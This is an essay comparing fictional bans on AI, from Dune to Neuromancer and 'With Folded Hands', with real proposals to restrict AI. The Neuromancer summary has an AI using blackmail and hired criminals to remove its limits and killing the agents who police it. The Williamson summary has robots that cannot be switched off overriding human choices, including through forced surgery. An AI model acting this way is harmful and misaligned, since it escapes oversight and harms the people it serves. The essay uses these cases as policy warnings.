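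Trained people now do the work of computers. Mentats memorise huge amounts of data and calculate probabilities for noble families. The navigators of the Spacing Guild take a drug that lets them see a little of the future, which they need to steer starships safely. The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood, learn to control their own bodies and to read and manipulate other people. They have run a secret breeding program for generations. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* (1981) describes the revolt as the painful birth of a new science of inner experience, in which people trust their trained senses instead of instruments.

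*Dune* greatly understates what people would lose by giving up computers. A Bene Gesserit elder says the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop, an idea that may comfort people who worry about losing their skills to AI. But the novel's characters can replace computers only because Herbert gave them a drug and powers that nobody has. If all eight billion people alive today did one calculation a second, they would need about four million years to do the 10<sup>24</sup> that MIRI would allow for training a single model.

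The novel is more convincing about politics. *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune* (DiTommaso, 1992) explains how the revolt brought technology almost to a halt and contributed to a rigid society with "a place for every man and every man in his place". The Guild's monopoly on space travel also gives it control over much of banking and military policy. A labourer on the desert planet Arrakis would probably never earn enough to leave.

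These institutions are powerful partly because skilled people are much harder to copy than software. Anyone with a copy of a navigation program could start a rival shipping company, but a navigator needs years of training, which the Guild controls. A tool-AI world could have a milder version of this problem. If the law required licensed experts to approve what AI does, their professional bodies would have a reason to keep licences scarce.

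It is hard to tell how much of the feudalism comes from the ban, even within the novel. DiTommaso points out that the assembly of noble houses was already 2,000 years old soon after the revolt. Personal force shields also help the nobles by making guns less useful and favouring people with expensive training in hand-to-hand combat.

### What was the revolt against?

Herbert never wrote a novel about the revolt. In 2002, sixteen years after his death, his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson began a trilogy of prequels in which the last free humans fight an empire of machines ruled by an AI called Omnius. Gwern's *Dune notes* collects what Frank Herbert wrote on the subject and argues that he had no such robot uprising in mind.

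In *Dune*, the same elder says that people handed their thinking over to machines hoping to become free, but this only let "other men with machines" enslave them. In a later novel, a ruler who has inherited his ancestors' memories says the rebels were attacking "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". Another character who has ancestral memories wishes she had an obedient machine to advise her. Gwern observes that this wish would be very strange if she remembered a machine that had tried to exterminate humanity.

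Herbert's nonfiction supports this reading. O'Reilly quotes a 1968 newspaper article in which Herbert imagined a future revolt against computers, after people had used stored data to persecute those with unpopular opinions. In a later book about home computers, he dismissed the fear that computer intelligence would defeat human intelligence.

Herbert did write about killer machines, though. One of his later novels includes a vision of a possible future where machines hunt down the last people. Willis McNelly, who edited an encyclopedia of *Dune*, said he and Herbert had planned to write their own prequel about the revolt, so Herbert might have added to the story if he had lived longer.

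The two versions support different policies. If machines enslaved people, as in the prequels, a ban on superintelligence would deal with the main danger. If people used machines to enslave other people, as in Herbert's own account, they could do the same with tool AI. The rebels in *Dune* got rid of the machines, yet 10,000 years later an emperor and a few noble families still rule nearly everyone.

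### Police, priests and physics

The ban in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is the most like those campaigners want today, because it allows AI but limits how intelligent it can become. Companies and rich families own AIs, and the Turing police keep a register of them. Every AI has a built-in device that can destroy it. An AI called Wintermute uses money and blackmail to recruit criminals, who help it remove its limits and merge with a second AI. When Turing agents arrest one of the criminals, Wintermute kills the agents. The story is a useful warning that inspectors may need to watch the people around an AI as well as the AI itself.

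In the game *Warhammer 40,000* and the novels based on it, humanity forbids AI because intelligent machines once rebelled. A priesthood on Mars controls technology and treats most invention as close to heresy. Because of the ban, servitors do much of the routine work that intelligent machines could do. Servitors are people whose brains have been partly destroyed and connected to machinery.

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics vary across the galaxy and make superintelligence impossible in the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, so no police are needed to prevent it there. Superintelligence can exist farther out, so the limit works only as long as everyone stays inside it. Human researchers travel outwards and wake an ancient, hostile superintelligence, which others finally stop by extending the Slow Zone over a large part of the galaxy. This strands or destroys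 a great many innocent civilisations. Vinge thought real superintelligence was probably only decades away, and changing the laws of physics allowed him to write about a distant future that still had people in it.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes a world without a ban. Robots called humanoids arrive with instructions to serve people, obey them and protect them from harm. They take over all the work, then forbid anything that might cause an injury, such as driving or carpentry. People who remain unhappy get brain surgery. The inventor of the humanoids tries to destroy them, fails, and has the operation himself.

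The humanoids follow their instructions faithfully, but nobody can change the instructions or switch the humanoids off. By Aguirre's definition, people have lost meaningful human control. The story works better as a warning about compulsion than about leisure. People in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* also have no useful work, but they may still climb a mountain if they want to.

### The worlds compared

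| World | What the ban covers | What people use instead | Who enforces it | Who gains power | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | Inventions of the previous 271 years | Older machines and manual work | Magistrates, helped by public disgust | Opponents of machinery | Hardly anyone tries |
| *Dune* | Machines that imitate the human mind | Mentats, navigators and the Bene Gesserit | Religion and custom | Nobles and the organisations that train experts | The planet Ix makes and sells devices close to the line |
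| *Neuromancer* | AI above a certain level of intelligence | Weaker AI | The Turing police | The owners of legal AIs | An AI recruits human accomplices |
| *Warhammer 40,000* | All thinking machines | Servitors and priests | The priesthood and the state | The priesthood | Heretics build them in secret |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Superintelligence, inside the Slow Zone | Human minds and ordinary computers | Physics | Superintelligences outside the zone | They travel outwards |
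| "With Folded Hands" | No AI, but most human activity | Humanoids | Humanoids | Humanoids | Nobody succeeds |

Most of these bans cover far more than Aguirre, ControlAI or MIRI would ban. The Erewhonians don't even allow watches. The people in *Dune* gave up ordinary computers as well as superintelligence, so *Dune* is weak evidence that a world with tool AI would become feudal.

In *Erewhon* and *Dune*, the ban holds mainly because people are horrified at the thought of breaking it. Relying on horror costs much less than inspecting data centres and may work for longer. But horrified people don't distinguish well between dangerous machines and harmless ones, and their horror makes a ban very hard to lift. Bostrom has the same worry about campaigns that make superintelligence shameful. A taboo could ruin the plans of people who only want to delay superintelligence, though it would suit those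 who never want it.

None of these societies is flourishing, although Erewhon comes closest. Its people are healthy, good-looking and mostly kind, but they imprison the sick, and their universities discourage original thought. When the narrator suggests that progress depends on some people wanting to do better than others, a professor agrees, "and therefore we object to progress." The lack of happier examples is probably due less to the effects of bans than to the difficulty of building a plot around a society that is a good place to live, such as one that had restricted AI sensibly and was working to cure malaria.

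### What a story can show

Fiction is useful for finding mechanisms and drawbacks that a policy paper might miss. Treaty drafters may think hard about chips and inspectors without asking who will train the people who replace the machines, or whether an AI could hire someone to remove its limits. Readers who find such a question in a novel can then check whether a real proposal addresses it.

A story can't show how likely any of this is. Added details make a story more convincing but less probable. Suppose the history behind *Dune* needs five things to happen: people revolt against computers, they win, trained experts take the computers' place, the experts' organisations become monopolies, and society stops changing. If each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. A reader who finds every step believable could easily guess a much higher figure.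 Butler told Darwin that his chapters on machines were meant to show "how easy it is to be plausible".

In his 1968 article, Herbert imagined people rising up and destroying most of the world's computers around the year 2000. Because he gave a rough date, we can compare his scenario with what happened, which is rarely possible. People were buying computers at that time.
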